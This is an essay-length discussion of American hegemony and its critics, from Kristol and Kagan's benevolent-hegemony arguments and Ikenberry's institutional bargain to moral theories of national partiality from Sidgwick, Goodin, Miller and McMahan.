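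When people complained of American arrogance, Kagan replied, "compared with whom?" He could not imagine France, China, Germany, Japan or Russia using the same power better, and thought even the British had been worse. This reply only answers people who want a different hegemon, so Kagan argued separately against a multipolar world, which would have none. Great powers had fought each other regularly in the eighteenth century, when several of them were roughly equal. And the governments calling for multipolarity in the 1990s were unwilling to pay for it. European countries were cutting their defence budgets and would not take the lead in the Balkans. Kagan thought France and Russia wanted an "honorary multipolarity", with an equal say in decisions without an equal share of the burden.

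Near the end of the essay, Kagan conceded that the Soviet Union had "disciplined" Americans into generosity and that this discipline was now gone. If Americans were generous partly because they had a dangerous rival, then their interests and principles coincided partly because of that rivalry, and removing every rival might make them diverge.

Kristol and Kagan returned to the subject in 2000 with *The Present Danger*, published in The National Interest, to explain why other states had not formed an alliance against the United States. They argued that it was too powerful for them to try, and that they had less to fear because its foreign policy contained an unusual amount of morality. If other states hold back because they trust the United States, bad American conduct should make them start balancing (arming or allying to limit American power), but if they hold back because resistance is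 hopeless, American conduct could get much worse before they did anything.

### Where interest and principle parted

The most obvious difficulty for this case is that the United States has supported many dictators. In 2000, Kristol and Kagan called these alliances "tactical deviations" from a broad strategy of promoting democracy, made when American security was in immediate danger. Krauthammer was more exact in a footnote to his 2002 essay, where he argued that such an alliance was justified if it helped to defeat a greater evil and ended with the emergency. He noted that the United States had stopped "coddling" Stalin once Hitler was beaten, and had helped to remove Augusto Pinochet in Chile and Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines as the Soviet threat receded.

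The alliance with Stalin meets this test well. The Cold War cases are harder, because that emergency lasted about forty years and Washington decided when it was over. Chileans under Pinochet and Filipinos under Marcos had no say. Even if each alliance was defensible, American interests and principles conflicted for much of the period when they supposedly agreed.

Bosnia is a better case for Kristol and Kagan. The first Bush administration decided that the United States had no vital interest there and stayed out. The war grew, and the United States eventually had to send thousands of troops. Kristol and Kagan argued that an early threat of force might have stopped the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, with a much smaller commitment, so the moral policy would also have been the prudent one. They may well be right, but nobody can know what an earlier threat would have achieved.

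Principles can also conflict with each other, as they did at the end of the 1991 Gulf War. The United States freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power in Iraq. According to Brent Scowcroft, President Bush's national security adviser, going on to Baghdad would have broken promises to allies and exceeded the United Nations resolutions. Kristol and Kagan thought American troops should have gone on and stayed until a friendlier government took root, as the United States tried to do after 2003. Keeping promises and removing a tyrant are both moral aims, and believing that morality and national interest generally agree doesn't help a president choose between them.

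China is an example of how pursuing a principle can create a conflict of interests. In 2000, Kristol and Kagan wrote that the Chinese government could never be a real partner because American ideals threatened its hold on power. They also wanted American policy to hasten the fall of the Communist Party. A Chinese government that believed them would have good reason to arm, and its doing so would then seem to confirm that partnership had been impossible.

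These cases are consistent with the claim of harmony, because "almost always" allows exceptions and "fundamental" excludes interests that turn out to be short-sighted. But the same qualifications make the claim a poor guarantee. A country that depends on American goodwill needs to know how the United States will act in the exceptional case, when helping that country would be a burden or exploiting it would bring a benefit.

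Even if American interests really were in harmony with those of other countries, this would protect those countries only if the American government recognised it. Kristol and Kagan spent much of their 1996 essay complaining that Americans were indifferent to the benefits of their own hegemony. Kindleberger had described the same problem in 1930s America.

### Conservatives against the crusade

Some of the sharpest early criticism came from other conservatives. *Why Some Neo-Cons Are Wrong About U.S. Foreign Policy*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute in 1997, called benevolent hegemony a contradiction in terms. It argued that a self-righteous bid for dominance would turn rivals into open enemies and make allies resentful and nervous, and that American diplomacy had worked best when it opposed would-be hegemons such as Germany and the Soviet Union.

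The article also denied that the policy was Reagan's. Reagan had used the language of freedom against an aggressive enemy, which is different from making an enemy of a country because it is slow to adopt American values. He was also cautious with force and sent troops abroad fewer times in eight years than Clinton did in four.

Both sides cited John Quincy Adams, who as secretary of state in 1821 had warned that America should not go abroad "in search of monsters to destroy". Kristol and Kagan asked, "But why not?" They thought the advice had suited a small country among European giants. America was now the giant and could contain or destroy many of the monsters, so they argued that merely setting a good example had become "a policy of cowardice and dishonor".

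The Foreign Policy Research Institute article replied that a country looking for monsters will always find them, even if it has to create them. It also restored the part of Adams's warning that Kristol and Kagan had left out, that America might become "the dictatress of the world" and no longer rule its own spirit. I think this is the better reading of Adams. Kristol and Kagan answered the worry that America was too weak to go looking for monsters, but Adams also worried about what success would do to the country, and that danger grows with American power.

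Kagan took this tradition more seriously in 2008. He traced it from Patrick Henry, who in the 1780s accused the supporters of the Constitution of wanting an empire, to Senator Robert Taft, who feared that power over other nations would lead to imperialism "however benevolent its purpose". He answered that Americans had pursued ambitious and moralistic policies since the founding, so neoconservatism was nothing new. That is a fair reply to people who blamed a small clique for the Iraq war, but it doesn't show that Henry, Adams and Taft were wrong.

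Reason's *Foreign Policy Folly*, a review of a book that Kristol and Kagan edited in 2000, added the libertarian objection that preparing for war increases taxation and state power at home. It also argued that if a hegemon openly made trouble for hostile states, it would encourage them to balance against it. Kristol and Kagan had answers to some of these objections. They now wanted $60–100 billion more a year, but that would raise defence spending only from 3 to 3.5 percent of national output. They did not propose to attack every dictatorship, and thought that acting early might mean fewer interventions overall. They also thought that foreign resentment came from American power itself, so more tact would not remove it.

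### *The World America Made*

By 2012, Americans were worried about decline, and Kagan wrote *The World America Made* to persuade them that their country could still lead. He argued that the spread of democracy, the growth of prosperity and the long peace among the great powers had all depended on American power. He wrote that good ideas need great powers to champion them because merit alone does not make them win.

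A review by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, pointed out that Kagan admitted he could not prove this. Nuclear weapons, trade and changing attitudes to war might also explain the peace. Kagan had considered these and judged American power decisive, but the period has no comparison case that would separate its effect from theirs.

The review also argued that American protection creates the weakness that seems to justify it. Allies free-ride, as Gilpin had noted, and their small armies then become evidence that nobody else could provide that protection. The American share of the world's military spending rose from under 30 percent at the end of the Cold War to close to half by 2012. Kagan himself thought that Germany and Japan would have made different choices about rearming without the United States. This weakens his 1998 argument that Europeans' small military budgets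 showed they did not want multipolarity. Europeans might have wanted more independence but seen no reason to pay for protection they already had.

### Kagan and Kristol on American power in 2025–26

In the December 2025 discussion *Robert Kagan on Trump’s Foreign Policy and the New World Disorder* (Conversations with Bill Kristol, 2025), Kagan described the postwar order as a bargain. The United States promised to defend its allies reliably and not to exploit their dependence. In return, former great powers such as Britain, France, Germany and Japan gave up responsibility for their own security. He thought the Trump administration had broken both promises by casting doubt on its guarantees and demanding what amounted to tribute through high tariffs. Kristol broadly agreed, and added that a United States whose favour foreign governments could buy would make any world order less stable.

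In *America vs. the World* (2026), Kagan declared the American order over. He argued that the United States still had the means to sustain it but had decided not to, and would now use its power to destroy what it had built. In March, he wrote in *America Is Now a Rogue Superpower* (2026) that the American war with Iran was leaving the country weaker and more isolated than at any time since the 1930s. By July, his summary was "We blew it", in Brookings' *Will China replace America on the world stage?* (2026).

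Both men still believe the world was better off under American leadership. Some allied leaders partly agree. *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026) quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, who said in January that the strongest powers had always exempted themselves from the rules "when convenient", but also that American hegemony had helped provide public goods such as open sea lanes.

Kristol and Kagan warned from 1996 on that Americans might tire of leading. They gave much less thought to the possibility that the United States would stay powerful and active but turn on its own allies. Nothing in their argument guarded against this, because it depended on American leaders seeing their interests in a particular way. Kagan now says that every president from the Second World War until Trump shared a basic liberal outlook, and that much of America's earlier restraint came from geography.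 With an ocean on either side, the country had little need to conquer anyone overseas. He said its foreign policy would have been different if it had been where Germany is.

The allies' response will help show why they accepted American leadership for so long. Kagan expects them to rearm, which would suggest that they accepted it because they trusted the United States rather than because they thought resistance was hopeless. But rearmament takes years, and he thinks they are humouring Trump in the meantime because they have little choice. He also expects a heavily armed Germany to frighten its neighbours and a Japan without American protection to build nuclear weapons. If he is right, the allies can protect themselves from American abuse only by reviving the rivalries that he wanted American power to suppress.

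## Liberal hegemony: power that accepts limits and wins consent

The neoconservatives relied on American leaders to see that other countries' interests were also America's. Liberal theorists of hegemony argue that a dominant state can have good reasons to limit its own power through institutions that make the limits hard to remove. If they are right, other countries' ability to correct the hegemon need not depend on who governs it.

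### The bargain after a war

*After Victory* (2000), by the political scientist John Ikenberry, begins with a state that has just won a major war. The winner can use its new power to dominate the others, withdraw, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order that the others will support. Weaker states fear being dominated or abandoned, so the winner has to reassure them that it will do neither.

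The winning state limits its power by joining institutions whose rules also apply to itself, and by giving weaker members a say in decisions. It forgoes some of what it could have taken by force. In return, the other states commit to rules that the winner likes, and stay committed after its advantage shrinks. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, under which losing an election is bearable because the winners can't do whatever they want and may lose next time.

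A hypothetical example shows why a hegemon and its partners might both agree to rules. Suppose their cooperation is worth 12 units in each of two periods, but they waste 2 of those units if they fight over every dispute. Without rules, the hegemon takes 8 of the remaining 10 while it is strong and only 3 after it declines. The proposed rules split the full 12 equally in both periods. Over the two periods, the hegemon therefore gets 12 with the rules instead of 11 without them, and its partners get 12 instead of 9.

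| | Hegemon: early | late | total | Partners: early | late | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 8 | 3 | 11 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Binding rules | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The hegemon and its partners both gain overall from the bargain, but each would at some point do better to break the rules, the hegemon early on and its partners later. The bargain is therefore worth signing only if the rules are hard to escape. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at making such commitments, partly because outsiders can see how they make decisions and can try to influence those decisions. A proposed security guarantee failed in 1815 mainly because the states involved, including Russia under the erratic Tsar Alexander, could not credibly commit to it.

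The bargain also depends on the hegemon expecting to decline. If it could take 8 in both periods, it would accept only rules that gave it more than 8 of the 12. In his 2011 sequel, *Liberal Leviathan*, Ikenberry concedes that leaders who expect their dominance to last have less reason to limit their own power. He compares accepting limits to buying insurance. In countries moving towards democracy, ruling parties often strengthen the courts when they expect to lose office. A state that expected a permanent lead in AI would have little reason to accept such limits.

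### NATO and the postwar economic institutions

Ikenberry's main example is the period from 1944 to 1951, when the United States led the founding of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations and NATO, the alliance with Western Europe and Canada. As the most productive economy, the United States wanted other countries to open their markets. Smaller countries would be reluctant to depend on trade unless they could predict the terms, so the United States had to accept common rules too.

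NATO dealt with its European members' fear of abandonment by committing the United States to Europe's defence. It also gave them a regular place to argue with Washington and bound West Germany to its former enemies. Ikenberry argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made it less likely that the West would exploit their weakness. NATO's survival after the Cold War fits his theory, but also fits the simpler explanation that the allies had no better protector.

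The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad called the American position in Western Europe an "empire by invitation", because European governments had asked for American money and protection. David Lake's 2009 book *Hierarchy in International Relations* treats authority between states as this kind of bargain, in which the dominant state provides order and the others accept its right to direct some of their affairs. The dominant state keeps that right only while it provides order and stays within the agreed limits.

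The postwar bargain was unequal and did not include every state. Ikenberry admits that the United States tried to lock other states in while leaving itself as free as possible. He also limits his account largely to the rich democracies. In much of East Asia the United States dealt with client states one at a time, and he describes its involvement in Latin America and the Middle East as often "crudely imperial". So his theory at best explains how a hegemon came to treat some of its allies well.

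### Should the United States have stayed engaged?

By 2012, after the Iraq war and the financial crisis, many American scholars wanted their country to give up much of this role. In *Don't Come Home, America*, Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth defended "deep engagement", keeping American security commitments in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East. They argued that the critics exaggerated its cost. Planned cuts would bring defence spending to just under 3 percent of national output by 2017. Two analysts at the Cato Institute had estimated that ending every alliance, bringing all the troops home and making deep cuts to the forces would save $900 billion over ten years. But few critics wanted to go that far, and the savings from milder plans were unclear. Also, no major power had armed or allied against the United States in twenty years of unipolarity.

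The three authors set out the benefits more briefly in the Belfer Center's *Why America Should Not Retrench*. Without American protection, Japan and South Korea would probably build up their forces, which might provoke China. Several countries, including Egypt and Saudi Arabia, might seek nuclear weapons. American commitments also protected trade and gave Washington leverage to shape economic rules in its favour. The United States, they wrote, "extracts disproportionate benefits" from the world economy it supports.

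Critics of liberal hegemony call their preferred policy restraint. Barry Posen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote in 2013 that the existing strategy "makes enemies almost as fast as it slays them" (quoted in Carnegie Corporation, 2015). According to The Diplomat (2014), he also complains that American protection turns rich allies into free riders and others, especially Israel, into "reckless drivers" who take risks because they expect a rescue. In *The Case for Offshore Balancing*, Mearsheimer and Walt (2016) blame American attempts at regime change for much of the turmoil in the Arab world. Their alternative, offshore balancing, would leave regional powers to contain a rising rival and send American forces only if those powers failed. A chapter in the Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics* adds that alliances are likely to fail where war is most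 likely and are unnecessary in most other places.

Much of the disagreement is about Iraq. Brooks and his co-authors treat the invasion as an exception to a sound strategy, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *America the Strong*. They point out that a large military presence allows a country to fight such wars but doesn't require it to, and that Britain and France also intervene abroad without an American-style strategy. Mearsheimer (2019) argues in *Realism and Restraint* that the war was no accident, because liberal democracies have a "crusader impulse" that is very hard to resist when no rival constrains them. One war can't settle this, but Britain and France could hardly have invaded Iraq by themselves, so military capacity matters even if using it is a choice.

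Both sides mostly ask what is good for the United States, and they agree that American guarantees lead allies to arm less. Posen calls this free riding, while Brooks and colleagues count it as an advantage because it slows the spread of military power. For the allies, arming less makes it harder to do without American protection.

The article also describes the United States as "not strongly constrained by its institutional commitments", and gives this as a reason the benefits of those commitments far outweigh the drawbacks. This is hard to reconcile with Ikenberry's theory in *After Victory*, in which the constraints make American power acceptable to others. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, had already doubted that institutions could effectively limit a hegemon. Perhaps loose constraints are enough to reassure partners who already trust the hegemon, but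 then those partners are relying on its good sense, much as they would under the neoconservative version.

### Telling consent from dependence

European governments asked for American protection when they were poor and afraid of the Soviet Union. Ikenberry's own theory predicts that weaker states will be more eager to sign an agreement when power is more lopsided, because they have more to fear from a hegemon that isn't bound by rules. Their eagerness is therefore poor evidence that they had much choice. Similarly, Lake judges American authority over a country partly by how many American troops it hosts and whether it has other allies, but these would measure dependence equally well.

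The response to a member that wants to leave is better evidence. In 1966 France withdrew from NATO's integrated military command and told American forces to leave, and they did. Ten years earlier, Soviet troops had crushed Hungary's government days after it announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact. This large difference supports the claim that the American order rested more on consent than the Soviet one did. But few allies could have refused the United States at so little risk, because France had its own nuclear weapons and other NATO members between it and the Soviet army.

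In January 2026, the Canadian prime minister described the allies' position with a story borrowed from the Czech dissident Václav Havel (Carney 2026, *Davos 2026*). In the story, a greengrocer under communism puts a party slogan in his window. He doesn't believe it, but he wants to avoid trouble, and the system survives because everyone else does the same. Carney said that countries like Canada had also put a sign in the window by praising the rules-based order they prospered under, while knowing that its rules applied unevenly.

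On this account, Canada consented because it valued the benefits, and pretended by keeping quiet about the rest. Carney had a political reason to sound disillusioned, having won the 2025 election on a campaign against Trump. His admission still suggests that allied praise was never a reliable sign of approval.

It has become less reliable since. *The Predatory Hegemon* (Walt, 2026) describes foreign leaders competing to flatter Trump because those who challenge him risk harsher treatment. South Korea's president gave him a gold crown. Carney argued that a country that negotiates alone with a hegemon and accepts what it is offered is only performing sovereignty "while accepting subordination".

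### Whether the strong state can untie itself

Ikenberry says that the strong claim in *After Victory* was that the United States had bound itself too tightly to its institutions and alliances to break free. The weak claim was that a president could try, but wouldn't want to, and would face consequences for trying. The book appeared just before George W. Bush's administration, which did try to break free. In 2011 Ikenberry replied that Bush had lost legitimacy and cooperation abroad and had retreated in his last years in office. Brooks and colleagues added that Bush had turned away mainly from security bodies such as the United Nations and had left the economic institutions alone.

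Neither reservation was very reassuring by early 2026, since the second Trump administration had used both trade and military protection to pressure allies. Walt recounts that in July 2025 the European Union accepted a one-sided trade deal, hoping to keep American support for Ukraine. Japan and South Korea got lower tariffs by promising to invest in the United States. Trump repeatedly said he wanted to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally, and threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed him. In December 2025, Danish military intelligence warned that the United States no longer ruled out using force against its allies.

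He treated institutions much the same way. He withdrew from the Paris climate agreement and imposed sanctions on senior officials of the International Criminal Court. When the International Maritime Organization was about to approve a charge on shipping emissions, his administration threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs and sanctions, and the members put off the vote for a year.

Walt calls this predatory hegemony. All great powers try to get the better of their rivals, but a predatory hegemon does the same to its allies. It would rather gain 2 while an ally loses 1 than gain 3 while the ally gains 5. A benevolent hegemon would take the second deal, because it expects to be safer and richer if its partners prosper. Posen had more mildly called Trump's first-term policy "illiberal hegemony", because Trump kept American primacy but stopped exporting democracy and stayed out of many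 multilateral trade agreements (quoted in The National Interest's *John Mearsheimer on International Relations, Great Power Politics*).

The Trump administration said that allies had been exploiting the United States. Trump called trade deficits a "rip-off" and insisted that allies pay for their protection. In August 2025, White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said that his deals were "leveling the playing field for our farmers and workers" and bringing in trillions of dollars of investment, and that foreign leaders were eager to take part.

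The complaint about defence has some force, and Posen had made it about Europe and Japan years earlier. The complaint about trade is weaker, because Americans receive goods for the money they spend abroad. Americans also pay most of the cost of the tariffs, according to Walt, and the damage to allied economies makes it harder for allies to spend more on defence. A fair account of the burdens would also include the disproportionate benefits that Brooks and his co-authors thought the United States received. Ikenberry himself wanted to renegotiate the American bargain in 2011, but through common rules and with more authority for other states. Trump prefers to deal with countries one at a time, which gives the United States more leverage over each.

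These events refute the strong claim. They also make it hard to believe that either institutions or rivals can keep a hegemon generous. Walt thinks the United States treated its Cold War allies well because it needed them against the Soviet Union, which is close to what Kagan conceded in 1998. But Walt also considers China an economic and military peer of the United States today, and that rivalry has not led the United States to treat its allies well.

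The weak claim has held up better, though the president plainly did want to. Carney said that Canada had signed twelve trade and security deals on four continents in six months, as well as new partnerships with China and Qatar. He said it was also working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the largest cloud-computing companies). The European Union made trade agreements with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur. After Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50 percent, India's prime minister flew to China for a summit with the Chinese and Russian leaders.

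Walt expects such moves to leave the United States poorer and less influential, but he does not expect a great coalition against it. The losses also come slowly, and much of the harm will fall on later presidents. In the worked example, a leader who cares only about the early period prefers 8 to 6, whatever happens afterwards. Ikenberry's bargain works only if leaders value their country's position after they leave office, and institutions can't give them that motive.

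Meanwhile, the allies have to get through the early period. Carney's target of doubling Canada's exports to countries other than the United States is ten years away, which is two and a half US presidential terms.

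## Putting one's own nation first for the good of all: the moral argument

The neoconservatives thought that American interests and moral principles almost always agreed, so they seldom had to say what a state should do when a policy would benefit it but harm others more. Some moral philosophers defend putting one's own nation first without assuming such harmony. They offer an impartial justification, which counts everyone's interests equally but can still support a practice that favours some people. For example, children probably do better with one or two adults who put them first than they would if every adult divided their attention equally among all children. Someone who cared equally about all children could therefore approve of parents who favour their own. The argument for national partiality applies the same reasoning to governments.

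### Sidgwick on the part and the whole

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, in *The Elements of Politics* (1891), held that a state, like a person, acts rightly when it promotes the happiness of everyone its actions affect. He called it immoral to treat a state's own interest as its highest end. But he also thought people usually do most for the general happiness by aiming at something narrower. He took his reason from the legal philosopher John Austin, who wrote that by habitually looking after others, a person neglects what he knows accurately for what he knows imperfectly. A finance ministry, for example, knows far more about its own country's pensioners than about those on the other side of the world.

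Another of Sidgwick's reasons was that the societies of his time could not do without national feeling, because sympathy with humanity at large was too weak and too rare to replace it. He therefore accepted that states could restrict immigration if it threatened their cohesion, although he expected free immigration to benefit the receiving country in most cases. He thought the ideal of the future might be a cosmopolitan one, under which a government keeps order in its territory but has no right to decide who lives there or to reserve the land's advantages for any one group.

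Both reasons depend on circumstances. If governments came to understand foreigners' needs better, or if people came to care more about foreigners, Sidgwick's argument would justify less partiality than it did in 1891.

It also has a limit, on which Sidgwick allowed no compromise. When the interest of the part conflicts with that of the whole, the part must give way. In his 1897 essay *Public Morality*, he attacked what he called "national egoism", the doctrine that a state may do anything that serves its own interest. He thought something could be said for plain selfishness as a philosophical position, but could find no plausible argument for the view that citizens must sacrifice themselves for their state while the state owes nothing to the rest of mankind.

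Sidgwick did not expect states to act selflessly. He thought it was usually in a state's interest to respect international rules as long as its neighbours did, and that a state which sent armies into remote quarrels would do little good for itself or the world. But he thought a powerful state should generally be ready to help stop a clear aggression nearby, even when its own more obvious interests were safe.

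Sidgwick also considered the objection that a government is a kind of trustee and so should not be generous at its people's expense. He accepted this only in the rare case where the world needs a costly intervention. The government may then need public support before it takes the risk, and private citizens have a duty to help provide that support. A democratic hegemon therefore can't escape the obligation by citing a lack of public support, because on Sidgwick's view the obligation passes to the voters.

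### Goodin's lifeguard

The political philosopher Robert Goodin (1988) began *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* by pointing out that international law in several respects requires a state to treat foreigners better than its own citizens, which is odd given the usual view that we owe more to compatriots. A state can conscript its citizens living abroad but not foreigners living within its borders. It can harm its own people by diverting a river upstream of them or letting factory fumes reach them, but it may not do the same to people across a border. American law capped the liability of nuclear reactor operators at $560 million, but Goodin wrote that if a reactor in Detroit had melted down and contaminated Canada, international law would not have let that cap limit the damages owed to Canadians.

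If shared nationality simply made every duty stronger, the duty not to harm compatriots should be stronger than the duty not to harm foreigners. Yet a country may impose burdens on its members that it must not impose on outsiders. One explanation is that a country works like a club for mutual benefit. Members may have to bear burdens because they share in the gains, which outsiders have no claim on.

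Goodin thought this explanation failed because countries don't choose their members as a club for mutual benefit would. Such a club would admit foreign workers who had contributed for years, but many countries deny them full membership. It would also exclude people born with disabilities so severe that they will always receive more than they contribute. Countries don't exclude them, and most people think that is right.

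His own explanation is that special duties are general duties assigned to particular people. Suppose a swimmer is drowning off a crowded beach. Everyone there has a duty to save the swimmer, but if they all rush in, they will get in each other's way and more people may drown. Appointing a lifeguard avoids this. The lifeguard has a special duty to rescue swimmers, but its moral force comes entirely from the duty everyone already had. Similarly, hospital patients do better when each is assigned a doctor than when every doctor divides the day equally among all the patients. On this view, national borders are an administrative device for matching people with a protector.

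A state may press its own citizens' claims hard only because everyone else supposedly has a state doing the same for them. Goodin compares a refugee to a hospital patient who, through a clerical error, was assigned no doctor. The whole staff is then responsible for that patient. States also need the means to protect their people, so if some have many people to look after and few resources, the others should help them or redistribute resources.

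Goodin thought the actual world met these conditions poorly. His explanation of why compatriots come first therefore led him to conclude that putting them first is often, and "perhaps ordinarily", wrong.

### Miller's objection that nations are more than a convenience

The political theorist David Miller argues in *And Who is My Neighbour?* that a nation is a real community, and that belonging to it creates duties much as friendship does. A friend whose car has broken down on the way to the airport can expect a lift that a stranger can't. Most people would not justify this as the best way to help stranded travellers in general. Miller argues that a shared history and a continuing wish to live together create a similar, if less intimate, bond among millions of people who will never meet.

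The two theories give different answers when a foreign government could look after people better than their own does. If Norway would look after some group of Danes more effectively than Denmark does, Goodin's theory gives a reason to consider reassigning them to Norway, though their attachment to Denmark would count heavily against it. On Miller's theory, the Danes have obligations to each other that would remain however well Norway governed.

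In *The Limits of National Partiality*, Jeff McMahan partly agrees with Miller. McMahan thinks common sense recognises two sources of moral reasons, the equal worth of all people and our particular relations with some of them, and that neither reduces to the other. But he warns against basing partiality on feeling alone. If caring more about some people were enough to justify favouring them, racists could justify favouring their own race in the same way. McMahan places favouring one's own nation somewhere between favouring one's own children, which is widely accepted, and favouring one's own race, which is widely condemned.

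Miller's theory may appeal to a hegemon because it lets a state favour its own people without first showing that the world gains, but it also imposes strict duties towards outsiders. A state must not exploit them, for example by forcing them into one-sided trade, or impose political authority on them without their consent. These duties rule out much of what hegemons have done, even when the results were good. Miller also thinks that a country which refused to share scientific knowledge or technical advances merely to keep its relative advantage would be acting illiberally, in an old sense he takes from Cicero, who thought people should give others what they can share with almost no loss to themselves.

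McMahan adds that a defensible nationalism must be consistent, giving every nation the same permission to put itself first. He does not think the view that our nation alone may do so, while the others must submit, is worth discussing. If the United States may put Americans first, then Canada may put Canadians first, including by making itself harder for the United States to pressure.

### How much partiality the benefit can justify

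Suppose a hegemon can choose between two ways of leading, and that without any leadership, it and the rest of the world each get 0. The numbers measure wellbeing, so a unit is worth the same whoever receives it.

| | Hegemon | Rest of the world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leadership | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Policy B | 6 | 20 | 26 |

A hegemon that chooses policy A can truthfully say that everyone is better off than they would be with no leader. This is a good answer to someone who wants no leadership, but it doesn't justify choosing A over policy B, under which the hegemon would have 4 less and the others 15 more. An impartial justification of partiality rests on its benefits to everyone, so it can't support the extra partiality in A, which makes the total smaller.

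The hegemon might reply that policy B is not really available, because leading is expensive and a government that neglected its own people would soon lose office. This is a serious point, but it justifies only as much partiality as the government needs to stay in office and keep leading. If voters insist on a gain of at least 5, policy B already satisfies them.

Even if the voters insist on 10, the hegemon could choose B and ask the others to contribute 4. It would then have 10, as under A, and the others would have 16 instead of 5. To defend A on impartial grounds, the hegemon would have to show that its voters will not support leading for less than 10 and that nobody can arrange such a payment. It would also have to answer Sidgwick, who would say that the voters ought to accept less.

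Miller's theory gives the hegemon more freedom, because it lets a state give its own people's interests extra weight whether or not others benefit. But this freedom is limited too. If the government counts each unit for its own citizens twice, policy A scores 25 and policy B scores 32. A scores higher only if the government weights its citizens' gains more than 3.75 times as heavily as everyone else's. Miller proposes no such number, and he treats duties to outsiders as limits on what a state may do. If policy A worked by forcing other countries into one-sided trade, it would be wrong however much the hegemon's citizens gained.

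The example also leaves open what the hegemon must do for countries that no policy reaches. Goodin's argument would require it to do more than choose B. A state that relies on the division of labour to excuse its partiality must help make that division work, just as bathers who don't want to be responsible for rescues must make sure the beach has a lifeguard. A hegemon would therefore have to help failing states, do its share in finding homes for refugees, and avoid weakening other governments so much that they can't protect their own people. Keeping every potential rival poor would undermine the arrangement that was supposed to make the hegemon's partiality acceptable.

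### The hegemon as judge in its own case

In practice, the hegemon has to estimate the numbers in a table like this one, and it has an interest in the answer. The zeros in the top row are especially convenient for it. Suppose the other states could have organised themselves and gained 8, as critics of hegemonic stability theory think they sometimes can. Policy A would then leave them 3 worse off than they would have been without a leader, but a hegemon that sincerely believes chaos is the only alternative will never notice this.

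Sidgwick argued in his 1890 address *The Morality of Strife* that in most wars between modern states, both sides believe they are right. During the Franco-German war of 1870, the French mocked the German emperor's pious statements because they were sure the invading Germans knew they were brigands. Sidgwick favoured arbitration but expected states to accept it mainly for minor disputes. He thought that on the gravest matters each nation would have to judge its own cause for a long time to come, and that this was among the plain duties civilised people performed worst.

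He suggested three steps for doing it better. A nation should first look at the dispute from its opponent's position, using its own principles. It should then ask whether it follows those principles when they impose duties on it as well as when they give it claims. Finally, if the two sides really hold different principles, it should look for some truth in the other side's.

This advice is sensible, but Sidgwick's own example shows how little it may achieve. He wrote in the same address that the world often seemed clearly to gain when advanced nations absorbed "semi-civilized" neighbours, as England and Russia had done in Asia and France in Africa. He admitted that it was hard to say when this was legitimate and thought other civilised nations might reasonably object, but he did not give the people being absorbed a comparable say. Sidgwick was an unusually scrupulous thinker who had just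 explained how nations deceive themselves, yet he still found that his own country's empire was often good for everyone.

Miller, in *The Political Philosophy of Henry Sidgwick*, attributes the weakness of such passages to the weight Sidgwick gave to common sentiments and beliefs when he applied the principle of utility. In imperial Britain, the most familiar sentiments were those of the rulers. Sidgwick recognized the danger in general terms, citing Adam Smith's observation that conscience needs real spectators to keep it awake, and that it goes wrong when partial spectators are near and impartial ones are far away.

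The problem is probably worse for a hegemon than for an ordinary state. Most governments that might arbitrate its disputes depend on it for trade or protection, and those that don't are often its enemies. It can therefore dismiss nearly all its critics as hostile or ungrateful.

Sidgwick also argued that once people accept that a government may break moral rules for the nation's sake, the government will start breaking them to keep itself in power. Historically, leaders have often failed to keep the national interest separate from their own. A hegemon's leaders may therefore start out putting their country ahead of the world but end up putting their own interests first, even at their country's expense.

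### When the losers are not the gainers

"The rest of the world" in the example also includes many parties, so a gain of 5 might mean that one region gains 15 while another loses 10. A utilitarian such as Sidgwick could accept this if there were no better option, because the total still rises. But the region that lost 10 has not benefited from the hegemon's leadership.

In Goodin's legal examples, a government may impose some burdens on its own citizens because they belong to a scheme that is supposed to look after them in other ways. A citizen whose farm loses water to a dam can still vote, claim a pension and call the police. A foreign farmer downstream gets none of this from the government that built the dam, so that government has much less right to take the water. By the same reasoning, a hegemon can't justify sacrificing a small country for the stability of the whole system unless that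 country gets some of the benefits of membership, such as compensation or a share in decisions. A few hegemons might accept this condition, but it would make them much more like a federal government than most of their citizens want.

The dollar is the best-documented case of how large these gains and losses have been in practice. The moral point does not depend on their size, because adding up the gains can't show that the losers have been treated fairly.

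### A division of labour among unequals

Goodin's hospital works because each patient has a competent doctor. His comparison with the law is closer to international politics, since states often argue against each other. He notes that lawyers may press their clients' cases as hard as they can only if everyone has a lawyer. If one side has a large firm and the other has no lawyer, the same conduct exploits the weak.

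A hegemon is in roughly the position of the large firm. Belgium and the Netherlands can each push for a better deal and may reach an outcome that is reasonably fair to both, but when a state that is far more powerful than all the others pushes equally hard, the weaker government may be unable to protect its citizens at all, even though that is formally its job. The usual permission to put one's own people first therefore weakens as a state's relative power grows. This is nearly the opposite of the common view that a hegemon earns some extra privileges by providing order.

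One could respond that the hegemon should take over the protection of countries that can't protect themselves. Goodin considered a similar challenge, that on his theory a poor state might properly volunteer to become a rich state's colony. He answered that this would follow only if the poor state's people had no strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power promoted their interests instead of exploiting them. He suspected that people found the idea absurd because at least one of these conditions was false.

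Goodin's answer is fair, but it makes his theory depend on how much people happen to value self-government. If the colonists were contented and well looked after, he would have no further objection.

### A kind master is still a master

Republicans such as Philip Pettit have a further complaint, which applies to policy B as well as policy A. Under B, the rest of the world gets 20 because the hegemon has decided to be generous. If the hegemon can return to policy A next year without anyone's permission, it still dominates the others in the republican sense, however well it treats them. Republicans traditionally compare this to having a kind master. A slave whose master never uses the whip is luckier than other slaves, but must still watch the master's moods and take care not to offend. Foreign leaders do something similar when they flatter an American president to avoid a tariff.

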